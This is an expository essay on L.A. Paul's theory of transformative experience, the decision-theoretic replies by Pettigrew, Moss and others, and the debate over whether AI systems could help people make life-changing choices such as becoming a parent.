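# L.A. Paul on transformative experience, and whether life choices can be delegated

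## Paul's argument about choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L.A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something they could not learn any other way and also changes what they value. Her standard example is becoming a parent. Other examples are going to war, emigrating and gaining sight after a life of blindness. Paul, a professor of philosophy and cognitive science at Yale, set out the idea in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, where she argued that people cannot make choices about such experiences rationally in the way they ordinarily try to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience*, Edna Ullmann-Margalit had already argued in 2006 that the biggest decisions fall outside rational choice because they change the person deciding. In a survey also called *Transformative Experience*, Villiger (2024)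 credits Paul's book with joining the change in knowledge and the change in values into a single problem and making that problem widely discussed.

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, starts with a childless couple who have the money and health to have a child and are deciding whether to. They try to imagine what having their own child would be like, compare that with life as a childless couple, and choose whichever seems better. She uses this example because nearly everyone approves of deciding this way. Guides for prospective parents tell readers to ask whether a baby would improve an already happy life, and how they see themselves in five and ten years. Paul concludes that a choice made this way is not rational, whether or not the couple choose to have a child.

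### The theory of choice behind the argument

Her standard of rationality comes from decision theory. The expected utility of an act is the value of each of its possible outcomes, multiplied by that outcome's probability and added up. A rational person picks the act with the highest total. Suppose the chance of rain is 30 per cent. Getting soaked is worth −10 to the person at the door, carrying an umbrella all day is worth −2 whatever the weather, and walking dry with free hands is worth 0. Leaving the umbrella at home then has an expected utility of 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 0 = −3. Taking it has −2, so the umbrella goes along. In general, for an act *a* and the states *s* that the world might be in:

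EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*, supposing *a*) × U(*a* and *s*)

P is how strongly the person believes that the world is in state *s* if they do *a*, and U is how much they value the result.

Nobody does this calculation when making a choice, and Paul does not ask them to. She allows for rough values, rough probabilities and forgotten possibilities, but she does require some reasonable estimate of each outcome's value.

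In the version of decision theory Paul has in mind, utilities are real states of mind, such as the strength of a person's desire for an outcome, and a rational person deliberates with them. Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, calls this the realist, deliberative reading, and much of her argument depends on it. Many decision theorists instead begin with a person's preferences among acts. They prove that, if those preferences satisfy certain consistency axioms, some assignment of probabilities and utilities ranks the acts by expected utility in the same order. The utilities then merely describe the preferences. A woman who prefers having a child, and whose preferences are consistent, therefore chooses rationally when she has one, without first needing to know its utility.

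Other theorists treat utilities as real states of mind but evaluate only the final choice. In Pettigrew's example, someone decides whether to take an umbrella by copying Mary Poppins. If taking it maximises expected utility, the choice is correct by this standard, however silly the reasoning. A couple could likewise choose correctly whether to have a child without any good reason for their choice.

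Paul's argument does not challenge either of these views, because it concerns what people can know. Pettigrew observes that to challenge them, Paul would have to show that the utility of parenthood is not even settled before the choice, which is a much stronger claim than that people cannot know it. Paul partly concedes this in the parenthood paper, where she says her result need not count against decision theory, since sophisticated theorists often treat it as a tool for evaluating choices and not as a method for making them. But the couple want to know what to do, and it does not help them to hear that one option is right by a standard they cannot apply.

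### Mary, Vegemite and a first child

The core of Paul's argument comes from a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. Frank Jackson imagines Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour and vision. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Jackson used the story to argue against physicalism, roughly the view that the physical facts are all the facts. Paul sets that dispute aside and needs only the claim that Mary, before she leaves, does not know what seeing red is like and cannot work it out from her colourless past.

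Paul argues that Mary therefore does not know whether red will delight or terrify her, or how strongly. Even if she somehow knew that she would feel joy, she would not know what joy at the sight of red is like. (Jackson's Mary, who has a complete science of the brain, might predict her own reactions. Paul's Mary cannot, because no actual chooser has that ability.) So if Mary wants to decide whether to leave based on what seeing colour will be like for her, she cannot assign a value to that experience.

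Paul argues that a first child puts a prospective parent in the same position. Before the birth, she has never seen and touched a newborn of her own. The exhaustion, the attachment and the hormonal changes, which new fathers also undergo, produce a state unlike any other in her life. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative because it teaches a person what something is like, which they could not have learned without it. The couple are basing their choice on what having a child will be like. Paul calls the value to a person of living through an outcome its subjective value. The parenthood paper mostly uses the narrower-sounding phrase "phenomenal value". In her 2015 replies to Pettigrew, Barnes and Campbell, quoted in McQueen's *Choosing to be changed* (2017), she speaks of the subjective value of "possible future lived experiences". The couple may have other aims too, such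 as passing on their genes, but the lived experience could be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else, so they cannot leave it out of the decision.

Paul argues that a rational choice needs at least an approximate value for each outcome. The couple cannot know with any accuracy what value having a child would have for them, and they cannot rationally act on a value they make up. Paul grants that they might guess right, but a lucky guess would not make the choice rational. Deciding against a child has the same problem, because it also means comparing their current life with one they have not experienced.

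The step most open to doubt is the comparison between Mary's first sight of red and having a first child. Mary has never experienced anything like colour, whereas many childless adults have had broken nights and loved someone helpless. Paul replies that minding nieces, nephews or younger siblings teaches only how to hold a baby and change a nappy. People who dislike other people's children often love their own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elizabeth Harman objected that caring for a much younger sibling does give evidence about parenthood, and Paul answered that Harman might then have already known what it was like, so a first child would not have been transformative for her. This answer saves the argument but narrows it, because a first child is then transformative for some people and not for others.

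Paul thinks testimony can't convey what a new kind of experience is like, for the reason David Lewis gave about Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread. No description conveys its taste, and being told that it resembles Marmite helps only people who have eaten Marmite. In the same way, she argues, parents' reports can't convey what having a child is like to someone who has never had one.

However, Paul allows in the paper that if a perfect physical duplicate of the chooser had a child and reported back on how to value it, the chooser could apply ordinary decision theory, although she would probably still not know what parenthood is like. Knowing how much one will value an experience is therefore different from knowing what it is like, and testimony could in principle supply the value, though real parents are not duplicates. Paul (2019) is more explicit in *Reply to Symposiasts*, where she writes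 that expert advice "solves the value gap problem" in one sense but not in another, because it cannot convey what the option is like. A man blind from birth who is told that green will be his favourite colour learns something about his future tastes but nothing about what green looks like. Pettigrew and others build on this distinction by assigning probabilities to one's own unknown utility, and Paul answers that a choice made on such grounds is not authentic.

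Relying on statistics about parents in general raises a related problem. In the surveys Paul reviewed for the 2015 paper, no group of parents reported higher overall emotional well-being than non-parents, although psychological studies gave more mixed results. Paul's character Sally has always thought a child would make her happy, but the statistics alone imply that she should stay childless whatever she feels, a conclusion Paul finds bizarre. On Paul's argument, a prospective parent can decide rationally only if she disregards her own feelings.

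Decision theorists also have rules for choosing under ignorance, which don't use probabilities. Maximin picks the act whose worst outcome is the least bad, and maximax picks the act whose best outcome is the best. In an unfamiliar restaurant in the Midwest, Paul's diner uses maximin and orders the plain steak. In a restaurant with enough Michelin stars, she uses maximax and orders the octopus. Both rules still need values for the outcomes. The diner can assign them because she has eaten steak and seafood before, but someone tasting Vegemite for the first time cannot. Paul argues that labelling the outcomes "delicious" and "disgusting" doesn't solve this problem, since the taster cannot tell how intense the pleasure or disgust would be.

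Paul's claim looks overstated for Vegemite. Maximin needs only a ranking of the worst outcomes, and anyone who likes marmalade already ranks it above a disgusting spread. Her claim is stronger for the choice of whether to have a child. Regretted parenthood and regretted childlessness are both bad, and nobody can rank them without some idea of how bad each would be.

### When the chooser's values change

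The parenthood paper's conclusion depends only on this ignorance, but the other half of Paul's definition raises a separate problem. An experience is personally transformative when it changes a person's core preferences or how it feels to be that person. A woman who now puts her career well ahead of having a family may put her child first once she is a mother, and be glad of it. She would then have reversed her ranking of life with a child and life without one. Even if she could foresee this change in every detail, she would still have to decide which ranking to go by.

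Paul's best-known illustration is the chance to become a vampire. The offer comes only once, and the choice can't be reversed. In her talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul says that modern vampires drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals, and that the chooser's friends and family have all converted already and say it is fabulous. In her *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), a vampire friend admits that drinking blood had seemed gross to him too, but explains that one has to become a vampire to understand the value of being one. So no human knows what the life is like, and becoming vampires has changed the tastes of the people who recommend it.

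In the 2019 replies, Paul compares the vampires' enthusiasm with the contentment of people who have had a frontal lobotomy. If the operation itself produces the contentment, the contentment is not independent evidence that the operation was right for them. Similarly, vampires can tell a human how she would feel as a vampire, but that doesn't settle whether she, as she is now, has any reason to become one. The comparison is loaded, since a lobotomy damages the faculties a person would use to judge it, and parenthood does not obviously do that. But the logical point also holds for gentler changes, and the worry has stayed with Paul. The book she is now writing deals in part with "fear of mental corruption", according to Ferriss in *The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts*.

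Paul does not conclude that the later self is deluded. In a recent interview with Scott Douglas Jacobsen, she describes people who did not want a child, had one, and would never wish the child away, and she says their earlier selves had not been wrong. She uses "transformative" neutrally, to cover Alzheimer's disease and disabling accidents as well as births. She also now puts more emphasis on the change in the chooser, and says the philosophical problem is that the person who decides is not the person who experiences the outcome. She restricts the problem to choices that morality and law leave open, and says the struggle falls mostly on people who are unsure, since some have always known whether they want children. In her 2015 paper she was harsher on people who were sure. She argued there that parents who say they chose a child because they knew they would be happy are rationalising, and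 that people who stayed childless because they knew they would not be happy as parents are deceiving themselves.

Paul (2015) argues in *Transformative Choice* that the decision to have a child cannot be rational if it rests on what the chooser thinks parenthood would be like. She states this condition each time, and does not claim that having children is irrational in itself. In a 2014 post for Oxford University Press, she said the same about becoming a vampire, and applied it to refusing the offer as well as accepting it. People can still choose on other grounds. They once had children because they needed an heir or more hands on the farm, and Paul leaves room for moral reasons. She also uses "rational" narrowly. She accepts, for instance, that grief over infertility is not rational where it comes from the belief that a child would have brought the most satisfying life. She calls that result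 disturbing, and denies that the grief is therefore wrong or blameworthy.

### Choosing in order to find out

Reasons for having a child such as wanting an heir or needing farm hands don't help the couple much, because they wanted to make a personal decision. Paul's 2014 book proposes that people choose such experiences "based on whether we want to discover who we'll become", in a passage that The Marginalian (2017) reprints. Instead of asking whether parenthood would be good, the couple ask whether they want to find out what it is like and how it will change them. The proposal is attractive because they can consult this preference now. McQueen gives the example of Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is thinking of volunteering at a hospital in war-torn Syria. Julia cannot know what the work would be like or what she would care about afterwards, but she does know whether she values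 new experiences and discovering how they change her. She can rationally go if she does, however the experience turns out, and rationally stay if she would rather not find out. On McQueen's reading, discovery replaces only the part of the decision that would have rested on imagining the future, and duties and commitments still count.

Villiger reports that the proposal found little favour. The most damaging objection comes from Bykvist (2019), in *Paul’s Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*. If a discovery is valuable because of how it feels to make it, people can no more know its value beforehand than they can know the value of the experience itself. Finding out how Vegemite tastes felt quite different to Bykvist from finding out what it is like to be a parent, so earlier discoveries are a poor guide to later ones. If Paul replied that discoveries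 are alike enough to extrapolate from, people could just as well extrapolate to parenthood directly, from sleepless nights and strong attachments, without appealing to the value of discovery. If the value instead lies simply in wanting to know, however the knowing feels, a person can be sure of it in advance. But Villiger points out that such a value no longer belongs to lived experience, and Paul has already argued that lived experience may outweigh values of every other kind.

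Bykvist adds that "I joined the war because I wanted to know how it felt" sounds frivolous and self-absorbed, and that a parent who gave the same reason for having a child would sound no better.

Paul's reply in the same 2019 symposium deals mainly with a related charge, that she values what an experience is like over morality. She answers that moral values matter but often permit both options in these decisions, and that someone about to give up one life for another wants to understand what she is losing. When Paul turns to discovery, she puts more emphasis on the self. In her view, people who choose parenthood well accept that they will remake themselves around the child, while people who decline it choose to stay who they are, even if they would have been happier as parents. This makes choosing for the sake of discovery seem less frivolous, because agreeing to be remade involves more than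 curiosity. It also bases the choice on a preference the chooser has now, which is the better side of Bykvist's dilemma. But Paul does not explain why the unknown quality of the new life could not outweigh that preference too. Nor does the wish to discover a new self help someone choose between two new lives, such as emigrating alone and having a child at home.

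## How decision theorists answer Paul

Most decision theorists who reply to Paul think the couple can choose rationally without appealing to the value of discovery. Expected utility theory handles choices with uncertain outcomes, and the couple can treat how much they would value parenthood as another uncertainty. They can assign probabilities to the possible values, as they would to the weather. Pettigrew calls this the fine-graining response.

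### An unknown utility as one more uncertain fact

Someone deciding whether to apply to adopt a child would normally distinguish two states of the world, one in which the application succeeds and one in which it fails. Pettigrew divides the first into several states, each of which specifies how much the applicant would value being a parent. The applicant doesn't know which state is the real one, but because these states already include the utility of adopting, the applicant only has to supply the probabilities.

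In Pettigrew's example, being a parent may be worth −12, 3 or 10 to you. Suppose that 30 per cent of parents report a value of −12, 60 per cent report 3 and 10 per cent report 10, and that you take these shares as your own probabilities. If the application is certain to succeed, the expected utility of adopting is:

0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8

If childlessness is set at 0, you should decline. Although 70 per cent of parents put a positive value on parenthood, the others put such a low value on it that the total is negative. The risk of rejection doesn't change this, provided a failed application leaves you no worse off than not applying. At a success rate of 12 per cent, a figure Pettigrew uses elsewhere in the paper, the total is about −0.1.

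Pettigrew points out in *Transformative experience and decision theory* (2015) that you can list the possible utilities of parenthood without knowing what it is like, since utilities are just numbers. Which number applies to you is a question of fact, and you can collect evidence about it.

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, also separate what an experience is like from how much it is worth. Most people don't know what a year of solitary confinement is like, but they can tell that it would be bad for them. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa also imagine a Mystery Closet at a funfair, which offers an experience almost nobody has had before. Entry is free, and thousands of customers have all said they greatly valued the experience, so a newcomer can rationally go in.

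Besides testimony, Dougherty and colleagues describe two ways to estimate the value of a new experience. One is to watch how people behave when they have it. A lifelong teetotaller, for example, can see that a laughing drunk is enjoying herself. The other is to compare the experience with similar ones. Someone who hates anchovies and soy sauce has reason to expect to hate Vegemite, and a childless kindergarten teacher who loves the work has some reason to expect to like being a parent. Dougherty and colleagues think partial knowledge of what parenthood is like is often enough for an estimate.

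Sharadin (2015), in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, argues that a chooser needs even less. Paul says that what parenthood feels like could outweigh everything else, and if it does, a prospective parent only has to predict whether it will be good or bad. A supertaster, whose taste buds are unusually numerous and sensitive, can predict that she won't like Vegemite without knowing how it tastes. This works when the evidence strongly favours one answer. But in Pettigrew's example, you should decline parenthood even though it has a 70 per cent chance of being good for you, so you also need to know how good or bad it might be.

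Dougherty and colleagues add that Paul's original argument would apply to far too many decisions. Accepting a first date has some small chance of leading to parenthood, so a person who cannot assign a value to parenthood cannot calculate the expected utility of the date either. Paul has since restricted the argument to high-stakes decisions, where testimony conflicts and the chooser's core preferences may change. Dougherty and colleagues agree that such decisions are hard, but they attribute the difficulty to the conflicting evidence and changing preferences, which are problems for decision theory in many other cases too.

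### Whether the choice is still one's own

Paul accepts that people can form probabilities about their own utilities, but she objects to the evidence behind them. Someone choosing between chocolate and strawberry ice cream remembers both and imagines eating each, while the would-be adopter can only consult statistics about other people. Paul argues in her 2014 book, in a passage Pettigrew quotes, that if being rational meant giving up our own point of view, we would face a future "determined by Big Data or Big Morality". She compares the adopter to someone who obeys a moral code they have never made their own. She considers such a choice inauthentic because the person has not made it from their own point of view with a real grasp of what the possible lives would be like.

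Pettigrew replies that the two people consult others for different reasons. A person who defers to a moral code uses the code's values in the calculation instead of their own. The adopter is trying to find out their own values, and treats other people's reports as evidence of what those values are.

He tests this with a survey in which 70 per cent of respondents value being a parent highly and 30 per cent do not. Lacking other evidence, you might reasonably be 70 per cent confident that you would value it highly. Suppose you then learn that the respondents' tastes differ drastically from yours in every other part of life. You would drop the 70 per cent figure, which shows that you were using the survey to learn about yourself. Somebody who only wanted to follow the majority would have no reason to drop it.

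I find no gap in this as an answer to the charge of following the crowd.

 

The rejoinder is weaker against Paul's later account of authenticity. In her 2019 replies, Paul says that an authentic chooser understands that the choice decides what kind of self she will become, and chooses on that basis. Paul's main concern is not whether the action flows from the person's true self. Someone could learn from a survey how satisfied she is likely to be and still lack this understanding of her choice. Dougherty and colleagues reply that people confuse two senses of "first-personal" deliberation: imagining an experience from the inside, and aiming to satisfy one's own desires. They think authenticity requires only the second, which testimony can help with. In their view, Paul's character Sally, who gives up the idea of having a child after reading the statistics, has simply learned something about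 what would satisfy her.

According to Villiger, Paul grants that testimony can sometimes make a choice rational, though usually not authentic. She makes an exception where science can predict the value of an experience very accurately. In such cases a person can rely on the prediction and still choose authentically, as when someone refuses heroin without imagining what it is like. This weakens her position, because it means a choice can be authentic even when the chooser does not know what one of the options is like. Whether a choice is authentic then depends partly on how good the evidence is, and parents' reports that split 30, 60 and 10 per cent are much less clear than the evidence about heroin.

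### Moss and the wrong group of parents

The philosopher Sarah Moss objects to the quality of the evidence. She holds that a probability judgement can count as knowledge, just as an ordinary belief can. Pettigrew illustrates this with a coin that has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads. One person knows the chance. Another gives the same figure because a coin expert gave it, but this time the expert had made it up. Both people are right and have good reason for their figure, but only the first knows the chance. Moss argues that a probability can be a reason for acting only if it amounts to knowledge.

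Statistics about other people often fail this test. Everyone belongs to many reference classes, the groups whose reports or outcomes someone might use to predict one person's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example based on Moss's work. Suppose half of those who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline one doesn't know that her chance is 50 per cent. Similarly, the adopter's figures come from all parents, but adoptive parents, gay fathers or parents with the same family support might report something quite different.

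In the adoption example, a small difference between groups is enough to change the advice. Move ten percentage points from the −12 group to the 3 group:

0.2 × (−12) + 0.7 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = +0.7

Now you should adopt, though a shift of just under six points would have been enough to change the answer. If all you know is that between 20 and 30 per cent of parents are very unhappy, the answer depends on which rule for imprecise probabilities you accept. A liberal rule permits any act that comes out best on at least one probability in that range, so you may adopt or decline. A conservative rule permits only an act that comes out best on all of them, and neither adopting nor declining does.

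Pettigrew replies that doctors face the same problem. A doctor knows that a treatment cured 98 per cent of trial patients and made 2 per cent severely worse. Her patient is seriously ill and may belong to a group that responds differently. By Moss's standard, the doctor doesn't know that her patient has a 98 per cent chance of being cured, so the figure gives her no reason to act. Pettigrew leaves open whether that verdict is right. He argues that Moss has found a general problem with statistics, whereas Paul meant to identify a problem specific to transformative experience and to choices people make for themselves.

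That reply distinguishes Moss's argument from Paul's, but it doesn't help the adopter, so Pettigrew also explains how to use the statistics better. He concedes that someone who copies a single figure and ignores every other group has unjustified probabilities. His remedy is to include the uncertainty about those groups in the calculation. In his example, he is moderately anxious and suspects that anxious parents value parenthood differently, though he doesn't know by how much.

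Suppose, using invented numbers, that you think anxious parents are equally likely to resemble all parents or to split 50, 40 and 10 per cent. Averaging the two gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and adopting scores −2.3. This takes both possibilities into account without ruling either out. Moss could still object that you don't know these probabilities, because some trait you never considered might matter. Pettigrew answers that this standard is too demanding, since nobody without a full account of the causes of rain could then know that rain is at least 50 per cent likely in the next ten minutes.

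Pettigrew argues persuasively that such probabilities can be justified, but another reasonable guess about anxious parents could still reverse the advice.

### Whether other people's numbers mean the same

The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs thinks decision theory never needed this repair. Villiger reports that Isaacs sides with the theorists who start from a person's current preferences, so he sees a transformative decision as simply one with a great deal of uncertainty. This view offers little to a couple still trying to form a preference.

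Isaacs also doubts that Pettigrew can formulate the theory he wants. One difficulty is that people's utilities have no common scale. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, describes the usual way of measuring them, which comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A person's best outcome gets 10 and their worst gets 0. If they are indifferent between a third outcome for certain and a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 25 per cent chance of the worst, the third outcome gets 7.5.

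The 10 and the 0 are arbitrary. Labelling the best outcome 100 would describe the same person equally well, and the third outcome would then get 75. So a parent's report of −12 has a definite meaning only relative to that parent's other utilities. If the unhappy parents in Pettigrew's example halved all their numbers, their preferences would stay the same, but −12 would become −6, and the expected utility of adopting would rise from −0.8 to +1.0.

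Thermometers avoid this problem because their makers agree on fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water. Two people's utilities would need similar anchors, for instance two outcomes that are each worth exactly as much to one person as to the other. These anchors have to come from some further judgement about how much different people gain or lose, because each person's choices between gambles show only how that person's own outcomes compare.

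The problem is most serious when reports are mixed. If every parent reported that parenthood was better than childlessness, stretching or shrinking their scales would never reverse that ranking. The objection therefore defeats the adoption example but not the Mystery Closet.

### Weighing present and future selves

Even an applicant who knew every utility in advance would face the second half of Paul's problem, because parenthood may change what they value. Pettigrew's 2015 paper proposes combining the values a person has at different times. For a life with moments 1 to *n*, the utility to use in the decision is a weighted sum:

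U(outcome) = β₁u₁(outcome) + β₂u₂(outcome) + … + βₙuₙ(outcome)

Each *u* is how much the person values the outcome at one moment of that life, and each β is the weight that moment receives.

Take an invented case with one present self and one later self, whose weights add up to 1. You now score adopting 2 and not adopting 6. As a parent you would score adopting 9. If the later self has weight *w*, adopting scores:

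(1 − *w*) × 2 + *w* × 9 = 2 + 7*w*

If you don't adopt, your values stay as they are and the score is 6 whatever *w* is. Adopting scores higher when 2 + 7*w* is greater than 6, which means *w* must exceed 4/7, or about 0.57. With equal weights, adopting scores 5.5, so you decline. The calculation leaves out how you would have scored childlessness as a parent, because you never become a parent if you don't adopt.

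The formula works with any *w* between 0 and 1. Pettigrew accepts this, and says the formula does little more than let people pose the philosophical question precisely. His three examples in a 2014 blog post, *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, suggest that no single weight suits every decision. In the first, you can pay £100 to join a 20-year waiting list for a Disney water park, knowing that you will have lost interest by then. Only your future tastes should count. In the second, you expect your views on immigration to become illiberal, and you can choose now the policy your country will have in 20 years. Pettigrew thinks you should go by your present values, because you regard the later ones as mistaken.

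In the third example, you must decide now whether to take a dream job abroad in 20 years. Taking it would end a friendship that you will by then value more than the job. Pettigrew thinks both your current and later values count here, and that the later ones count for more the longer you would hold them. Parenthood looks most like this case. But if the weight of values were proportional to the years you held them, a 30-year-old who expected to be a parent for 50 years would have to give almost no weight to their current values.

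Another option is to give more weight to selves whose values resemble your present ones. A left-wing voter could then give less weight to the right-winger she may become. This may also meet Paul's demand for authenticity, since the chooser doesn't defer to values she doesn't hold. Pettigrew warns of conservatism and of chauvinism about one's current values. A parent's priorities may be very different from yours without being wrong, and he thinks something has gone wrong if you decline to adopt a child merely because of that difference. Asking which values you would like to have doesn't help either, because you may be glad now to put friends before family, and glad as a parent to put family first.

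Randell reports that Isaacs sees no need for a compromise between selves, because your current utilities can already reflect your future ones. If you care about the satisfaction of the parent you would become, the 2 you give to adopting already includes that concern. This is simpler, but you still have to decide how much to care about values you don't yet hold, which is much the same question as how large *w* should be.

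Pettigrew developed the weighted sum in his 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, which he wrote after a long period of trying to decide whether to adopt a child. In a later blog post, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he describes treating himself in such decisions as a collective of selves with different values. The book also includes past selves in the collective, and it extends the fine-graining response to changes in values, so that a chooser can use evidence about how other people's preferences changed to assign probabilities to their own future preferences.

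The scale problem returns here, because the parent's 9 and today's 6 may not be on the same scale. If the parent's 9 were worth only 5 on today's scale, adopting would score 2 + 3*w*, and no weight could make it win. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettigrew's book tries to put the different selves' utilities on a common scale with a "matching intervals" solution. The encyclopedia leaves open whether this works, and cites research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare as a sign that such comparisons are difficult.

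Randell raises a different objection to the way the book measures utility. The von Neumann and Morgenstern method measures how much a person values an outcome they are sure to get, but risk can be part of what makes an experience valuable. A climber who was guaranteed to reach the summit of Everest would have a different experience from one who might fail. Randell argues that the same is true of many transformative choices, such as becoming a teacher in a school where one might become as jaded as one's colleagues. Randell thinks the danger to the child affects the value of parenthood only by lowering it, so the method could still misjudge that value.

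Paul herself objected in 2022 that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. A fair compromise may be the right aim when people with different values have to share one decision. But someone considering adoption is deciding whether to become one of those future selves at all, and Paul thinks they can't settle that by acting as a neutral judge between their present self and a parent they may never become.

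## The dispute over letting an AI choose

A computer could do much of what Pettigrew asks of people facing a transformative choice. For someone deciding whether to become a parent, it could collect parents' reports, find the parents most like that person and add up the expected utilities. L.A. Paul and the psychologist Paul Bloom disagree about whether people would, or should, be content to choose that way.

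*Uncomfortable Decisions* (Bloom and Paul, 2022) opens with a joke. A behavioural economist has an offer from a more prestigious university, which pays better but is in a less attractive city and further from her ageing parents. A friend reminds her that she studies decisions for a living and suggests listing the pros and cons, weighting them and adding them up. "For God's sake," she yells, "this is serious!"

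Bloom and Paul think the joke works because people dislike settling important matters by an impersonal procedure. In research they cite, people were happy to toss a coin to decide the order of authors on a paper, but not to decide whose life to save. They also mention a common reluctance to rely on algorithms. The evidence for this reluctance was already mixed in 2022. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) later found, in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, that people rated chatbot advisers as more rational and trustworthy than human ones.

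On this account, people dislike delegating a choice, which means letting someone or something else settle it, but they don't mind consulting, which means taking information or advice and keeping the decision. Someone wondering whether to have a child will gladly read the research and talk to new parents. Charles Darwin listed the pros and cons of marrying, but he still made the decision himself.

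Bloom and Paul doubt that distrust of the results is why people refuse to delegate. They imagine Perverse Man, who would be miserable in any hotel that other guests love. No such person exists, so anyone without other information has reason to prefer the highly rated hotel. The economist might likewise believe that adding up pros and cons works well, and still refuse to choose by the total.

### Three ways to take the job

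Bloom and Paul explain the discomfort by two things people may want from a decision, autonomy and authenticity. A person chooses autonomously if she makes the choice herself instead of handing it over, even if her reason is as silly as liking a hotel's name. She chooses authentically, in the sense Paul used against Pettigrew, only if she really grasps the lives she is choosing between.

Suppose the economist hires a benevolent AI. It finds out which jobs people like her have enjoyed most, somehow puts their scores on a common scale, and picks the job that scores highest. It also declines the other job on her behalf. She will probably say afterwards that she is happier than she would have been otherwise, but her choice was neither autonomous nor authentic.

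She could instead ask for the scores, draw up a decision tree, do the sums and sleep on it. She would probably end up in the same job. This time the choice is autonomous but not authentic, because she has not imagined either life. If she pictures herself in each job, compares the two lives and picks the one she prefers, her choice is both autonomous and authentic.

Bloom and Paul agree that people want to make the decision themselves. Bloom thinks making it themselves is enough, provided they trust the data. Paul thinks people also want to know how the choice will change them, and she thinks numbers can't capture what matters about a life. She sees the economist's anger as a sound reaction to that limit, not as prejudice against science.

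Bloom accepts that an AI that counted only happiness would be inadequate, because people also want meaning and moral purpose, but he argues that the AI could count those too. Some evidence suggests that parents have fewer pleasant experiences than non-parents but more meaningful lives, and a prospective parent can learn this without imagining what parenthood would be like. Bloom adds that anyone who prefers one option to another has already compared them on a common scale, even if that scale isn't numerical.

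Bloom's argument is stronger when the choice is transformative. Paul herself argues that a childless person cannot accurately imagine having a child. Such a person therefore can't imagine both lives instead of using the AI's scores, and she can't reasonably reject the scores for lacking something that no other method would give her. Paul's position is stronger for a choice between two fairly familiar jobs, because the economist can picture her days in each and may notice something that the scores leave out.

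### The dentist and the pianist

Paul also objects that a choice can change what you care about, which would be a problem even if the scores left nothing out. Suppose you could become a dentist or a pianist. As a dentist, you would report a happiness of +4 and praise your comfortable life. As a pianist, you would report only +2 but say that a life devoted to music was far more satisfying. In either career, you would be glad not to have chosen the other.

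An AI that maximises happiness will recommend dentistry. Paul worries that the dentist's +4 may not satisfy any preference you have now. Training as a dentist may replace your preferences with ones that a dentist's life satisfies.

Paul put the point more technically in her interview with Ferriss. Ordinary decision theory assumes what she calls act-state independence, by which she means that the chooser stays the same whichever act she performs. Someone who tries a new ice cream can judge it by the tastes she had before. If the ice cream changed all her tastes, she could no longer tell from her later approval whether it suited the person who ordered it.

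Suppose, for illustration, that you now score the dentist's life at 1 and the pianist's at 5, on the same scale as the later reports. If only later happiness counts, dentistry wins by 4 to 2. If your present and later selves get equal weight, as Pettigrew's sum allows, the pianist's life wins by 3.5 to 2.5. So an AI that looks only at later happiness gives your present self no weight, and it may not tell you so.

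Bloom agrees that choosing affects how people judge the results. People tend to like a thing more once they have picked it, even when they picked blind or the alternative was an identical cookie. He and Paul both conclude that this effect alone can't show that people want authenticity, since it occurs just as much in trivial choices. Paul's argument depends on a larger change, in what someone wants from the next thirty years, which a dentist's training could plausibly produce and a cookie does not.

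### Where Villiger thinks AI helps

Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, asks whether AI can help people choose rationally by the standard of expected utility. He assumes that the AI is unbiased and draws the right conclusions whenever the relevant data exist, and that its users can judge roughly how accurate it is. His objections would therefore still apply if the software improved.

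He approves of using AI for easy choices, where a person could rank the options unaided, given enough time. An AI can point out options and outcomes she hadn't considered. For example, someone about to try shellfish for the first time may learn that roughly 3 per cent of people are allergic to it. An AI can also save her from searching too long. It is rational to watch a film that Netflix recommends if the chance of finding a better one isn't worth another half-hour of looking. If she is unsure what she wants, an AI's questions may help her work it out.

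Villiger also finds a use for AI when two options are on a par. The philosopher Ruth Chang uses this phrase for options that can be compared, although neither is better and they are not equally good. Careers in medicine and philosophy may be on a par, since one serves other people and the other serves the pursuit of truth. Chang thinks people can then commit to one option by endorsing something about it, which gives them a new reason to choose it. A conversation with a chatbot may prompt them to find such a reason, or they may find one in its text and adopt it.

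A person can't commit herself to anything just by doing what ChatGPT recommends. Villiger argues this is because language models don't think, and so produce text rather than reasons. That premise is disputed, and he doesn't need it to reach his conclusion, because simply obeying a wise friend, who certainly does think, wouldn't commit her to anything either.

An AI that learns from behaviour may also fail to detect that two options are on a par. Someone who has committed to tennis over football will pick tennis again next week, as if she had always preferred it. The AI may then tell her that one option is better when the choice is still hers to make. Villiger suggests programming AI systems to flag such cases, which he thinks are typical of life-changing decisions.

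### Why prediction fails for a first child

Villiger's verdict on transformative choices is much less favourable, and his first objection concerns the data. A program can learn to predict reoffending from court records of who reoffended, but there is no comparable record of how valuable parenthood was to each parent, because people's utilities have no common scale. Researchers could ask parents for ratings from 1, "extremely unliked", to 7, "extremely liked". But the steps between ratings may be unequal, parents may understand the words differently, and liking is only part of what makes an outcome valuable.

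This shows only that ratings are crude. They may still be useful, since Villiger himself says that rational choice tolerates approximation. As with utilities, the crudeness matters most when parents' reports are mixed.

Netflix avoids the problem by predicting what people will choose instead of how much they will value it. Villiger argues that this can't work for parenthood, because choices reveal what is best for people only if they know which option is best for them, and people deciding whether to have a first child don't know that.

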